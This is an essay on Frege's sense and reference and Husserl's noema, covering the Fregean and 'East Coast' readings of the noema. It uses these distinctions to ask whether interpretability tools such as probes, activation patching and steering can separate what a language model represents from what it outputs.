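# Sense, Reference and Husserl's Noema: Can They Separate What a Language Model Represents from What It Says?

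## The question and the ideas it needs

In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege argued that a name has two kinds of meaning. Its reference is the object it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that object. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience as the person who has it lives through it), later described something similar to sense in every act of consciousness, including seeing and remembering, and called it the noema. Both men were writing about people. Researchers can now read, copy and edit the numbers from which a language model computes its next word, and *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) uses Frege's terms to describe the findings of such work.

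Suppose a language model is asked "Which planet is the evening star?" and prints "Venus". As it processes the words "the evening star", a list of several thousand numbers inside it changes. Those numbers might be about the planet, or only about some words that tend to occur together in English text. If they are about the planet, they might present it as a bright light in the west after sunset, as the second planet from the Sun, or in no particular way. We also need to ask how the numbers relate to the printed word, since the model could have printed something else. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's statements match what it represents needs a description of what it represents that does more than repeat the output.

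### Frege's puzzle about identity

Frege started from a puzzle about identity statements. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both name Venus, yet "The evening star is the evening star" is uninformative, while "The evening star is the morning star" was a discovery in astronomy. The meaning of a name therefore can't simply be the object it stands for. If it were, both sentences would mean that Venus is Venus, and nobody could have learned anything new from the second.

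Frege rejected the view that the second sentence is about words and means that two labels belong to one thing. Anyone can attach any label to anything, so a sentence about labels would record a convention, whereas the astronomers discovered a fact about the sky. The remaining difference is in how the names present Venus, one as a body visible in the evening and the other as a body visible in the morning. Frege called this "mode of presentation" the name's sense. A statement of the form "a = b" is true when a and b have the same reference. If they have different senses, it can also be informative, unlike "a = a".

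Separating sense from reference also allows for names that refer to nothing. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, cites Frege's example of "the least rapidly convergent series". Any mathematician understands the phrase and can show that it has no referent, because for every convergent series another converges more slowly. Frege took such cases to show that an expression can have a sense but no reference. Some later philosophers, including Gareth Evans, denied that this is possible.

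For Frege, a sense is distinct from both the object a word refers to and anything in a particular person's head. He explained this by comparing it to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is the reference. The image that the lens projects inside the telescope corresponds to the sense. It shows the Moon from only one side, but several people can take turns looking at it. The image on each observer's retina belongs to that observer alone, and Frege compared it to the private ideas that a word stirs up in one person and not in another.

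Whole sentences also have senses, which Frege called thoughts, and their reference is their truth value. If a sentence's truth depends only on what its parts refer to, then swapping two names for the same object should never make a true sentence false. Usually the sentence stays true, as when "Constantinople" replaces "Istanbul" in "Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia." But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives a case where the swap seems to fail. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent. Yet she would deny that she believes Clark Kent can fly, and most people would agree with her.

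A context, such as "Lois believes that ...", is referentially opaque when swapping two names of one object in it can change whether the sentence is true. Lois's ignorance of who Clark is explains why she does not draw the conclusion, but not how a sound rule of logic could lead from two truths to a falsehood. Frege answered that after "believes that" a name stands for its usual sense, so the two names no longer stand for the same thing and the rule does not apply. Others hold that the conclusion is true and merely sounds wrong. Descriptions of models raise the same question of whether a model that represents the evening star as bright thereby represents the morning star as bright.

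### Husserl's apple tree

Frege's examples are almost all linguistic, but Husserl's noema also applies to experiences without words. The noema is what is meant in an act of consciousness, exactly as it is meant, and its main component is a sense. In *Ideas* (1913), Husserl gives the example of looking with pleasure at a blossoming apple tree in a garden, which a person can do without saying a word. The tree can burn down, but McIntyre and Smith (1989), in *Theory of Intentionality*, quote Husserl's remark that the sense of the tree as perceived "cannot burn, it has no chemical elements, no powers, no real properties". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, Husserl held that the most basic kinds of directedness, including perception, are not essentially linguistic, and that the meaningful use of words depends on them. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing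 a noema is. Zahavi's *Edmund Husserl* contrasts Dagfinn Føllesdal's view that it is an abstract sense through which consciousness reaches its object with Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond's view that it is the object itself, considered as it is meant.

### Inside a transformer

People design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not choose what the model learns. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned by studying its internal mechanisms and relating them to its behaviour.

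A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training the model repeatedly predicts a token that the training procedure has hidden from it, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. Nearly all large models have used an architecture called the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the models Paperno describes, each vector has around 4,000 numbers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position and adds something to it:

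$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} + \dots + u^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector for the token, each $u$ is the contribution of one layer, and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the total after layer $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. No layer overwrites earlier contributions, but a later layer can cancel one by adding its opposite.

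Attention lets one position use information from others, so the activation at "star" in "the evening star" comes to differ from the activation at "star" in "the film star", even though both began as the same vector. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

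The numbers in an activation have no labels, so researchers mostly look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that track some property. If $v$ is such a direction, the size of the activation along $v$ should rise and fall with the property. Researchers use the working assumption that properties correspond to straight directions. One well-known feature, which Paperno mentions, responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of the bridge.

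A probe is a simple classifier trained to find a direction of this kind. To build one for Venus, a researcher could collect the activations from a thousand sentences, half of them about Venus under one name or another, and train the classifier to tell the two halves apart. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The researcher still has to check whether that information concerns Venus or some accidental difference between the two sets of sentences.

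The other tools intervene on the model's activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. For example, the first input might be "The planet known as the evening star is" and the second "The planet known as the red planet is". If copying the activation at the end of the descriptive phrase shifts the second run's prediction from "Mars" toward "Venus", that activation carries something the model uses to predict the name. Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When researchers amplify the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model starts describing itself as the bridge. A careful experimenter also tries a random direction of the same length, since a large enough change in almost any direction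 will disturb the output.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A vector of 4,000 numbers can hold a lot of information that no later layer uses, and a probe can detect it as easily as information the model does use. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as a property of the reader, here the probe, and treats what controls the model's behaviour as a separate causal question.

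Huang and Chang (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes small squares of an image in place of words, to count the objects in simple images until it made no mistakes. In the last layers, probes on the squares that contained objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations from one image's run into another's did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the activation of a single object from a two-object image into the run for a one-object image made the model answer 2. The copied activation probably did not carry an exact count, because with three or four objects such transplants pushed the answer toward the right total but often fell short of it. The study covered only one small model and 20 pairs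 of images, but one clear case is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can recover from it.

Similar gaps occur in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether relations between a concept and its parent category were readable from four models, and whether the directions that revealed them also controlled which words the models predicted. The relations were readable in all four, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the same directions often had only weak control. An earlier technique, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task.

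Interventions need checking as well. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the result of patching can depend on which prompts the researcher pairs, how much of the computation they copy and how they score the change. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, one steering experiment failed a check set in advance, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it. Even a flawless intervention leaves part of the evening-star question open. If editing an activation turns "Venus" into "Mars", the activation affects the output, but this might be because it represents a planet or because it represents a word.

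### Vehicle, sense, referent and output

The example contains four things that ordinary talk about "the model's representation of Venus" runs together.

| | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The numerical state that does the representing | The activation at "star" |
| Sense | The way in which that state presents its object, if it does | Perhaps as the bright light in the west after sunset |
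| Referent | The object in the world | The planet Venus |
| Output | The expression the model prints | The word "Venus" |

The planet Venus is never part of the model, so an experiment on activations can find at most a vehicle that stands in some relation to it. The vehicle also differs from its sense. Two models trained from different random starting values generally store the same information along different directions, so if both present Venus as the evening star, they use different vectors to do so. A researcher can also measure a vector's length or delete the vector, whereas a sense, like the one in Husserl's garden, has no length.

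No one can recover the sense from the output either, because a model may well print "Venus" in response to "the morning star" or "the second planet from the Sun". The printed word also has its own sense and reference in English, whatever one decides about vectors.

The output can also contain much less information than the state behind it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives this a precise form. Let $Z$ be the correct answer to a question, $R$ the last activation before the output, $S$ the model's scores for the candidate answers, and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes the scores from the activation, and the top candidate from the scores. Information about $Z$ can drop out at either step, and neither step can add any. So

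$$I(\hat{Z}; Z) \le I(S; Z) \le I(R; Z)$$

where $I(R; Z)$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$. The paper imagines a model that always picks the first of its options, while its score for the second option determines the correct answer exactly. Someone who saw only the picks would learn nothing about the correct answer. Someone who saw the scores would know it every time.

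### The step Frege does not supply

That last result can be reached without Frege, which points to a difficulty with the whole proposal. Sense and reference both belong to an expression. They distinguish an object from a way of presenting it, but they don't distinguish something inside a speaker from what the speaker says. The only inner thing in Frege's telescope comparison is the image on the retina, and he mentioned it only to set it aside.

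An activation resembles that retinal image in that it occurs in one system during one computation. But Schüle argues that it lacks the privacy that made Frege distrust inner images, because anyone with access can inspect a trained model, and models with similar data and training methods end up with similar representations. Even so, the vector is still a vehicle, and being public does not give it a sense.

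Paperno asks whether the distinction between referent, sense and form describes only our theory of language or also the models themselves. Anyone who says it describes the models must claim that activations have their own senses, separate from those of the input and output words. Husserl made a similar claim about acts of consciousness, and on Føllesdal's reading he did so by extending the notion of linguistic meaning. Applying the claim to a computation requires a separate argument.

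If the step succeeds, the activation and the printed words each have a sense and a referent that we can compare. The referents differ if the activation is about Venus but the model prints "Mars". Only the senses differ if the activation presents Venus as the evening star but the model prints "the morning star", and someone checking the model's astronomy would then find no error. If the step fails, the printed words have a sense but the activation has none to compare with it.

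## The noema as a sense that directs thought to its object

A state that contains no words can have a sense only if senses also exist outside language, as Husserl thought they do. On Føllesdal's reading, any act of consciousness is about something because it has a sense, and the senses of words are one special case. "Act" is Husserl's term for every experience that is about something, such as seeing a tree or hoping for rain. Føllesdal set out this reading in *Husserl's notion of noema* (1969), and David Woodruff Smith and Ronald McIntyre then made it precise enough to reveal its weak points.

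### Thinking of a centaur

Husserl's teacher Franz Brentano held that every mental act is directed toward an object, a property that philosophers call intentionality. A thought of a centaur is about something, and it differs from a thought of a mermaid, but there are no centaurs for it to be about. To solve this problem, Brentano placed the object within the mental act itself. Føllesdal replies that if the objects of acts are always in the mind, a person who looks at a real tree sees an inner object rather than the tree, and could equally have seen that object while hallucinating. But if the objects are always in the world, the thought of the centaur has nothing to be about.

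Husserl gave up the assumption that an act needs an object to be directed. As Føllesdal puts it, to be directed is simply to have a noema. The thought of a centaur has a noema but no object, while seeing the tree has both, and its object is the ordinary tree in the garden. Føllesdal made a second objection to Brentano in a 1990 reply to critics, which appeared in Hungarian as *Noéma és jelentés a husserli fenomenológiában* (2004). Even when an object exists, saying that every act has one does not explain how the act comes to be about it. Language offers a model for that explanation, since a phrase refers through its sense, and "the largest prime number" has a sense but no referent.

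McIntyre and Smith reach the same conclusion from the story of Oedipus, who wanted to marry the Queen, Jocasta, but did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same person. Marriage is simply a relation between two people, so when Oedipus married the Queen he married his mother. His desire, however, depended on how he thought of her. Giving the two desires different mental objects, his idea of the Queen and his idea of his mother, would not explain this, because Oedipus did not want to marry an idea. It would also lead to a regress, which Husserl points out in *Ideas I*, §90. If an act can be about a real person only by first being about a mental object that represents her, then it can be about that mental object only by first being about another, and so on. Whatever makes the act about Jocasta therefore can't be another object that the act is about.

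### Føllesdal's theses and their evidence

Føllesdal's 1969 paper consists of twelve numbered theses about the noema, each with references to Husserl's text. Six of them define the Fregean reading.

| Thesis | Main support in Husserl |
|---|---|
| 1. The noema is a generalisation of the notion of meaning | *Ideas I*, §124, extends the word "meaning" from speech to all acts |
| 3. An act relates to its object by means of its noematic sense | §129: consciousness relates to its object in and through the sense |
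| 4. The noema of an act is not the object of the act | §89: the tree can burn and its sense can't |
| 8. Noemata are abstract | §89 again: the sense has no chemical elements and no forces |
| 9. No one can perceive a noema through the senses | No explicit statement in any work Husserl published |
| 12. A noema consists of a pattern of properties together with the ways in which the object is given | §131 on the properties, §91 on the ways of being given |

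The first thesis is the main one, and Føllesdal says the others follow from it. His favourite evidence is a sentence in the unfinished third volume of *Ideas*, where Husserl writes that the noema is nothing but the generalisation of meaning to all acts. Husserl makes a weaker claim in §124, which he did publish. There he allows that the word "meaning" may change somewhat in sense when it is extended from speech to other acts, but he doesn't say how much.

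In the unfinished volume, Husserl's word for meaning is *Bedeutung*, which is Frege's word for reference, so a critic could take the sentence to support the opposite view, that the noema is the object. Føllesdal answers that Husserl had read Frege, objected to Frege's use of the word in the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), and proposed *Gegenstand*, "object", for what Frege called *Bedeutung*.

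The reading does not require that Husserl got his idea from Frege. Føllesdal notes that Bernard Bolzano and John Stuart Mill had drawn similar distinctions earlier, and he thinks that Husserl and Frege disagreed about belief. Frege held that the words after "Lois believes that" stand for their usual senses, whereas Husserl held that Lois's belief is about Superman himself and that the sense is only the means by which it is about him. The reading also does not make thought depend on language. Some critics objected that Husserl's noema is deeper than anything linguistic, and Føllesdal agrees that for Husserl the noema comes first and linguistic meaning derives from it. He says that calling the noema a generalisation of linguistic meaning does not imply that linguistic meaning existed first, because we may know linguistic meaning better and then notice that the noema resembles it.

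Føllesdal's best text for the fourth thesis is one that his opponents also use. Husserl calls the noema of seeing a tree "the perceived tree as such", and the opponents take this to mean the tree itself, considered just as the viewer sees it. Yet in §89 Husserl identifies the perceived tree as such with the sense, which can't burn. Føllesdal concludes that his opponents must either stop equating the noema with the perceived tree as such or admit that it is not the tree. This is a strong argument about §89, but the surrounding discussion is less one-sided. Nikolić (2016), in *Husserl's Theory of Noematic Sense*, points out that Husserl also says "everything remains as of old" in the perception after one sets aside the question of whether the tree exists. That would be an odd remark if the person's attention had just moved from a tree to an abstract entity.

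When critics asked what "abstract" meant in the eighth thesis, Føllesdal answered that noemata have no position in space or time and take no part in physical processes. They are like geometrical shapes, which many individual things can have. He adds that being outside time does not mean lasting forever. Words such as "before" don't apply to a noema, so it would be a mistake to picture one existing somewhere before anyone thinks with it.

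Føllesdal acknowledges that the ninth thesis has the weakest support, and he says that several others would need revision if it were false. He argues from the published *Ideas I*, which says that we see spatial things only in perspective, from one side at a time. Since we do not experience noemata in perspective, he concludes that we can't see them. Someone who takes the noema to be the tree as seen will reject the second premise, since the tree as seen is the tree from one side. There is better evidence in an unpublished manuscript, *Noema und Sinn*, where Husserl discusses looking at a Renaissance building. He writes that the perception has a sense, but the viewer perceives the building and not the sense. If the viewer closes their eyes and remembers the building, the memory has the same sense, and a mere fantasy could have it too.

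Føllesdal explains the twelfth thesis with the drawing that one can see as a duck or as a rabbit. The same light reaches the eye either way, but the viewer expects feathers in one case and fur in the other, and has different ideas of how the animal would look from behind. A noema combines such expectations into a pattern, so that what the person sees, touches and hears counts as the appearance of one thing. Sensation rules out most noemata, because they would not fit what the eye receives, but it never narrows them down to one. If later experience conflicts with the pattern, Husserl says that the noema "explodes" and another takes its place.

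Føllesdal reports that by 1983 a bibliography of writings on the noema listed 104 items that took issue with his paper. He replied that he knew of no passage in Husserl's work, which includes some forty thousand pages of manuscript, that contradicted his interpretation. He granted that many passages fit either his interpretation or the rival one, depending on how one understands the whole.

### One act, one noema, at most one object

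Smith and McIntyre (1971), in *Intentionality Via Intensions*, turned the reading into a small theory. Each act has exactly one noema, and each noema has at most one object, so the object of an act is "a (partial) function of the noema". A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. A partial function gives no output at all for some inputs, as the rule "divide 1 by this number" gives none for zero. If $N(a)$ is the noema of act $a$, then in symbols

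$$\mathrm{Obj}(a) = f(N(a))$$

where $N$ always has a value and $f$ sometimes has none. Brentano's problem arose from the assumption that $f$ must always have one.

Not everything in the noema matters to $f$. Husserl distinguishes what an act presents from its thetic character, which is whether the person sees it, remembers it, imagines it or doubts it. Smith and McIntyre accordingly divide the noema into a noematic sense $S$ and a component $T$ that corresponds to the thetic character. Only the sense determines the object:

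$$N(a) = \langle S(a),\, T(a) \rangle \qquad f(N(a)) = g(S(a))$$

Suppose that a person sees the apple tree, later remembers it exactly as they saw it, and then thinks of a centaur.

| Act | Sense | Thetic component | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the tree | $s$ | Seeing | $g(s)$ = the tree |
| Remembering it exactly as seen | $s$ | Remembering | $g(s)$ = the tree |
| Thinking of a centaur | $c$ | Thinking | None, because $g(c)$ has no value |

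The seeing and the remembering have different noemata but the same sense, so they have the same object. If the person remembers the tree from the other side of the garden, the memory has a new sense, $s'$, but still $g(s') = g(s)$. Many senses can therefore have the same object, as in Frege's Venus example, but each sense has at most one object. Føllesdal allows that two acts at different times can share an entire noema if they present the same thing in the same way and with the same thetic character.

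Hallucination shows that $g$ depends on more than the sense. McIntyre and Smith say that when a person hallucinates a tree, the experience has the same content it would have had if the tree had been there. The sense fixes what an object would have to be like, but whether $g(s)$ has a value depends on whether there is such an object in the garden. A Fregean can easily accept this, because linguistic senses behave in the same way. If a storm brings down the tallest tree in the garden, the phrase "the tallest tree in the garden" keeps its sense but refers to a different tree.

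### The parts of a noema

Smith and McIntyre give the example of a man called Smith who stands in Husserl's garden and sees a tree. They propose that the sentence "Smith sees the tree in the garden" roughly expresses the noema of his experience. "The tree in the garden" expresses the noematic sense, and "Smith sees" expresses the thetic component. They compare this with Frege's distinction between the content of a judgement and the act of judging that content to be true. They acknowledge that Husserl does not tell us to treat "Smith sees" this way. Taken literally, the proposal would also make Smith part of the noema, so no one else could share it. The sense of "sees" would be a better candidate for the thetic component. McIntyre and Smith later concede that Husserl says little about how this component works, and they mostly leave it aside.

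Husserl also divides the noematic sense itself. One part consists of predicates, which are the senses of phrases such as "is brown on this side" and "has rough bark". Some predicates concern features that the perceiver expects but doesn't see. Someone who sees a tree expects it to have a back of some colour, though perhaps no particular one, and these expectations belong to what the person sees the tree as. The list of predicates also has no end. In §149 Husserl calls an "and so forth" indispensable to the noema of a thing, since seeing something as a physical object includes taking it to have properties one hasn't yet discovered.

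The predicates must be predicates of something. A person who looks at a brown tree sees a tree that is brown, rather than seeing brownness and inferring a tree. If they turned their attention to the colour, the colour would be the object of the act. Husserl therefore adds a part in §131 that stands for the object alone, apart from its properties, and calls it the "determinable X". Put into words, the sense of seeing the apple tree in blossom is something like "this thing, which is an apple tree, which is in bloom, and so forth", where "this thing" corresponds to the X and the rest to the predicates.

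The X explains how a person can keep track of one object while almost everything about its appearance changes. Suppose the viewer walks around the tree, finds that the bark at the back is grey, and notices some moss:

$$s_1 = \langle X;\ \text{brown on this side},\ \text{has a back},\ \dots \rangle$$
$$s_2 = \langle X;\ \text{grey on this side},\ \text{mossy},\ \dots \rangle$$

The predicates differ, so these are two senses and belong to two noemata. They are senses of one tree because they share the X.

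Smith and McIntyre changed their view of how far the predicates can change before the X must change too. In 1971 they thought that a perception picks out its object through the X "probably together with some of its predicate-meanings". On this view, if the predicates change too drastically, the noema explodes, and the new noema has a new X and a new object. Føllesdal's account of the explosion is similar. In their 1989 essay, McIntyre and Smith consider a person who walks around a tree and discovers that it is a stage prop. The perception explodes, but the person still sees the same object, and the X still picks it out. The later view is more plausible. Someone who says "That isn't a tree after all" uses "that" for the thing they have been looking at, and the discovery would make no sense if a second object had replaced it. But on the later view, the X must determine the object without help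 from the predicates.

### Putting a noema into words

If a noematic sense is the same kind of thing as the sense of a phrase, we should be able to say which phrase has it. Many descriptions may fit the tree that Smith sees. Suppose it is the oldest tree in the county, but Smith doesn't know this. Then "the oldest tree in the county" refers to the right object but expresses the wrong sense. Smith and McIntyre use referential opacity to find the right phrase. The description has to make a true sentence when it fills the gap in "Smith sees ...", and "Smith sees the oldest tree in the county" is false if it is meant to report what Smith sees the tree as. Similarly, "Clark Kent" makes "Lois believes that ... can fly" false. Frege treated such failures as a puzzle about the logic of belief sentences, but Smith and McIntyre treat them as evidence about the content of an experience, because two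 predicates must differ in sense if swapping one for the other makes a true sentence false.

The test applies only when the sentence is read as a report of how things looked to Smith. "Sees" also has an everyday use in which the swap is harmless, as when a witness truthfully says "I saw the murderer" about a man who seemed at the time to be an ordinary passer-by. A description can also pass the test and still be incomplete, since "Smith sees a tree" is true but leaves out the bark and the leaves. Smith and McIntyre's full condition is that the description must have the same meaning as the one under which Smith sees the tree. This defines the right phrase more than it gives a method for finding it, though opacity does rule out many wrong ones.

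All this assumes that such a phrase exists. Husserl states the expressibility thesis in §124, where he says that the noematic sense "of any act whatsoever is expressible through 'linguistic meanings'". Smith and McIntyre support it with two of his other claims, that acts with different thetic characters can have the same sense, as seeing and remembering do, and that speaking is itself an act. So a remark about the tree can have the same sense as a glance at it, and the remark puts that sense into public words. This argument doesn't show that every perception has a sense that some remark could share, and for that they rely on Husserl's statement. They also go further than he did and claim that words can in principle express the whole noema, including the thetic component.

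They add in a footnote that sensory experience has a richness and a "fullness" that their account leaves out, and that without some modification the account can't explain how seeing something provides evidence for it. McIntyre and Smith later give the example of a red tomato. A person can think of the tomato as red with their eyes shut, but when they look at it, the redness seems present and not merely represented. Husserl attributes the difference to sensations, which he counts as part of the experience but not part of its sense. This division is compatible with the expressibility thesis, which concerns only the sense, but the thesis then leaves out much of what makes seeing different from thinking. The division also leaves open whether the sense itself ever contains something that can't be put into words.

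Husserl studied noemata through the epoché, in which a person suspends judgement about whether the object of an experience exists and reflects on the experience instead. Many readers have found it hard to know what this requires. Smith and McIntyre suggest that if words express noemata, a philosopher can describe the object exactly as the person experiences it and then study the meaning of that description. They think Husserl himself worked this way in practice. The thesis that words express noemata still does not explain what a sense is, and they admit that the nature of these abstract entities is as much a mystery in Husserl as in Frege.

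### The trouble with "this"

Smith and McIntyre asked what sort of word could express the X. In 1971 they considered the variable in a definite description, a pure name, the word "this" and the word "something", and found no clear answer in Husserl. By 1989 they had settled on "this". The X has to single out the tree without describing it, and "this" does so by pointing to whatever is in front of the speaker. They add that the X can't rely on the property of being in front of the perceiver, because the X would then be one more predicate. They say Husserl does not explain how the X specifies a particular object.

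But if the X is like "this", it conflicts with the formula. Take Dum and Dee Tweedle, identical twins whom McIntyre and Smith use for another purpose. Suppose a woman meets Dum on Monday and Dee on Tuesday, in the same place and light, with the twins dressed alike, and can't tell which one she is meeting. Each day she sees the man before her as "this fellow, who is one of the Tweedle twins". The predicates and the thetic character are the same on both days. If the sense of "this" is also the same, her two acts have one noema, and the function $f$ must give them the same object, even though she saw Dum on Monday and Dee on Tuesday.

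The facts about the garden caused no such difficulty. "The tallest tree in the garden" can refer to different trees at different times, but only because the trees themselves have changed. Here the twins have not changed at all, and the two acts differ only in which of the two men was standing before her. To get the right answer, the function needs that as a second input:

$$\mathrm{Obj}(a) = f(N(a),\, k(a))$$

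where $k(a)$ is the context in which the act takes place. This gives the correct man on each day, but it gives up Føllesdal's principle that a noema has only one object. It also weakens the third thesis, since the sense no longer determines by itself which man the woman's perception is about.

Husserl's remarks on the word "I" suggest a way to keep the original function, but only by making the noema depend on context. As the chapter *Noematic Sinn* explains, he distinguished the general meaning of such a word, which is the same for every speaker, from the particular meaning it has on one occasion, which determines whom the speaker refers to. The woman's "this" could likewise have had one particular meaning on Monday and another on Tuesday, which would give her two perceptions different noemata. But nothing in her experience distinguishes the two days, so the meanings would differ only because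 she met different men. Husserl could treat seeing and hallucinating alike because the noema depended only on the internal character of the experience, which would no longer be true. He was also dissatisfied with his treatment of these words and, according to *A Husserlian Theory of Indexicality*, later called it an "act of violence".

Smith and McIntyre took up the problem at length in their 1982 book, *Husserl and Intentionality*. Its chapter on acts that concern one particular individual, *Definite, or de re, intention in a husserlian framework*, applies a theory that they say goes "considerably beyond the basic Frege-like approach". The basic approach still works for thoughts that pick out their object purely by description. Someone who thinks that the author of *Waverley* was a Scot is thinking about whoever wrote the novel, whatever the context of the thought. McIntyre and Smith point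 out that such a thought has no X of the kind Husserl describes. Perception, which Husserl took as his model for every other kind of act, does have one.

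## The noema as the object itself, as it is meant

The Tweedle twins are a problem for the Fregean reading because it puts a sense between the woman and the man she sees, and that sense is the same on both days. Sokolowski and Drummond deny that anything comes between her and the man. On their reading of Husserl, the noema of Monday's perception would be Dum himself, considered just as he appears to her, and the noema of Tuesday's would be Dee. Scholars often call their reading the East Coast interpretation and the Fregean one the West Coast interpretation.

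### A change of attitude

Both camps accept that a person discovers the noema only through the phenomenological reduction, Husserl's name for the epoché and the reflection that follows it. They disagree about what that person then attends to.

In the natural attitude, Husserl's name for the outlook of ordinary life, someone in the garden takes the apple tree's existence for granted and wonders whether it needs pruning. In the reduction, they stop relying on that assumption and attend to how the tree appears, perhaps as lovely, and as having a far side they can't see. Smith and McIntyre see this as an inward turn, from the tree to the content of the experience. Sokolowski and Drummond think the person is still attending to the tree, but with a different interest in it.

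Suppose Anna is a mayor. A journalist who writes about Anna as mayor leaves out her marriage and her tennis, but "Anna as mayor" is still Anna. Likewise, the tree as seen is the tree itself, considered with respect to how someone sees it. Drummond (1992), in *An abstract consideration*, accuses the Fregeans of mistaking "an ordinary thing specially considered for a special thing". He was tempted to ask the other participants at a conference on the noema never to use the word again, because it had come to suggest an entity hidden in ordinary experience that the reduction reveals.

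Zahavi (2004), in *Husserl's noema and the internalism-externalism debate*, traces the disagreement to whether an act of consciousness needs something to give it direction. The Fregean thinks it does, and that the noema gives it that direction. To Sokolowski and Drummond, this makes consciousness sound closed off from the world until a noema is added. They hold that being directed at things is a basic feature of conscious experience. If so, there is no gap between act and object that a third entity would need to bridge.

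On this reading, the noema is not just the object, because a person who walks around a tree has many noemata of one tree, which appears differently at every step. Drummond, in *Noemata Senses, and Meanings* (1990), therefore calls the noema "neither ontologically distinct from the object nor simply identical with it". The tree is the one thing that appears in all these ways, including those the walker remembers or expects. Drummond agrees that we mean the object "through" its sense, but he thinks the object is the innermost part of the noema, and that we reach it as we reach the stone of a peach through the flesh.

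Aron Gurwitsch, an earlier phenomenologist whom Nikolić counts on the same side, held that the noema is to the object as a part is to a whole. Each view of the tree is then one part of the tree, whereas for Drummond the same whole tree appears in every view. Zahavi calls it a major mistake to conflate the two positions. Gurwitsch was revising Husserl as well as interpreting him. *Husserl's doctrine of noesis-noema* lists his proposals among changes to Husserl's account, including a change to the raw sensory material that Husserl thought consciousness interprets. Shim identifies a perceptual noema with a profile of the object, such as the front of a house, and concludes that we do perceive noemata. This contradicts Føllesdal's ninth thesis, for which he had the least evidence.

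### The evidence in Husserl's text

Husserl calls the noema "the intended as intended" or, in the case of perception, "the perceived as perceived". These phrases sound more like descriptions of a tree than of an abstract meaning, and Smith and McIntyre have to treat them as misleading. But given Føllesdal's point about §89, the wording alone doesn't settle whether the noema is the object as it is meant or an abstract meaning.

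The sentence "everything remains as of old" gives the object reading better support. Husserl adds that the perception is still a perception of "this blossoming apple tree, in this garden", and he keeps using words such as "lovely" and "attractive", now in inverted commas. Nikolić reports Drummond's argument that these words still name properties of the tree, taken only as they appear in this experience. A Fregean can answer that the inverted commas make the words stand for their senses, as "believes that" does for Frege. This reading is possible, but it doesn't explain why Husserl says that everything remains as of old.

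Drummond also argues that the Fregeans read the *Logical Investigations* into *Ideas I*. In the earlier book Husserl studied only the act. The act's "matter", as he called it, determined which object the act was about and how the act presented it. Matter was a universal, so two acts could instantiate the same matter, as two apples instantiate the same shade of red. This theory does resemble Frege's. *Intentionality*, a chapter on Husserl's early views, describes how Smith and McIntyre arrive at their mediating entity by combining Husserl's early criticisms of Brentano with Frege's semantics. By 1913, Drummond argues, Husserl had brought the object itself into the investigation. He could then say that a perception and a memory agree because they are of the same tree, and he no longer needed a universal to explain it.

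The Fregeans can reply that in *Ideas I* Husserl himself compares the core of the noema with his old "matter" and the thetic characters with what he had called the "quality" of an act. Smith and McIntyre accept that his view changed, and say that senses stopped being universals and became abstract particulars. But Husserl describes the core as the *correlate* of matter, which suggests that matter belongs to the act and the core to what the act is about, so the comparison gives the Fregeans less support than they need. The case against them also doesn't depend on Drummond's history. Banchetti-Robino (1994), in *Føllesdal on the notion of the noema*, argues that Føllesdal misunderstood Husserl's terminology, but rejects the idea that Husserl radically changed his view of how meanings relate to acts.

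Sokolowski objects that Smith and McIntyre mistake the kind of theory Husserl was offering. They use the noema to explain how consciousness comes to be about anything, but in his view Husserl's philosophy "does not provide devices, it merely describes". On this reading, Husserl can describe how consciousness is directed at objects without positing a hidden entity that directs it. Føllesdal would reply that mere description leaves open the question he had pressed against Brentano. Husserl's ambitions also seem larger than Sokolowski allows. Willard, in *Finding the Noema*, quotes his claim in §97 that the noematic side of experience holds the only conceivable solution to the deepest problems about knowledge. Careful description can solve a problem, but Husserl evidently wanted to make clear how knowledge of the world is possible.

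### The tree that cannot burn

The hardest passage for the object reading is still §89. The Fregean argument from it uses Leibniz's law, which says that if $a$ and $b$ are one thing, whatever is true of $a$ is true of $b$:

$$a = b \;\Rightarrow\; \big(F(a) \leftrightarrow F(b)\big)$$

Husserl says that the tree can burn but the noematic sense cannot, so they are two different things.

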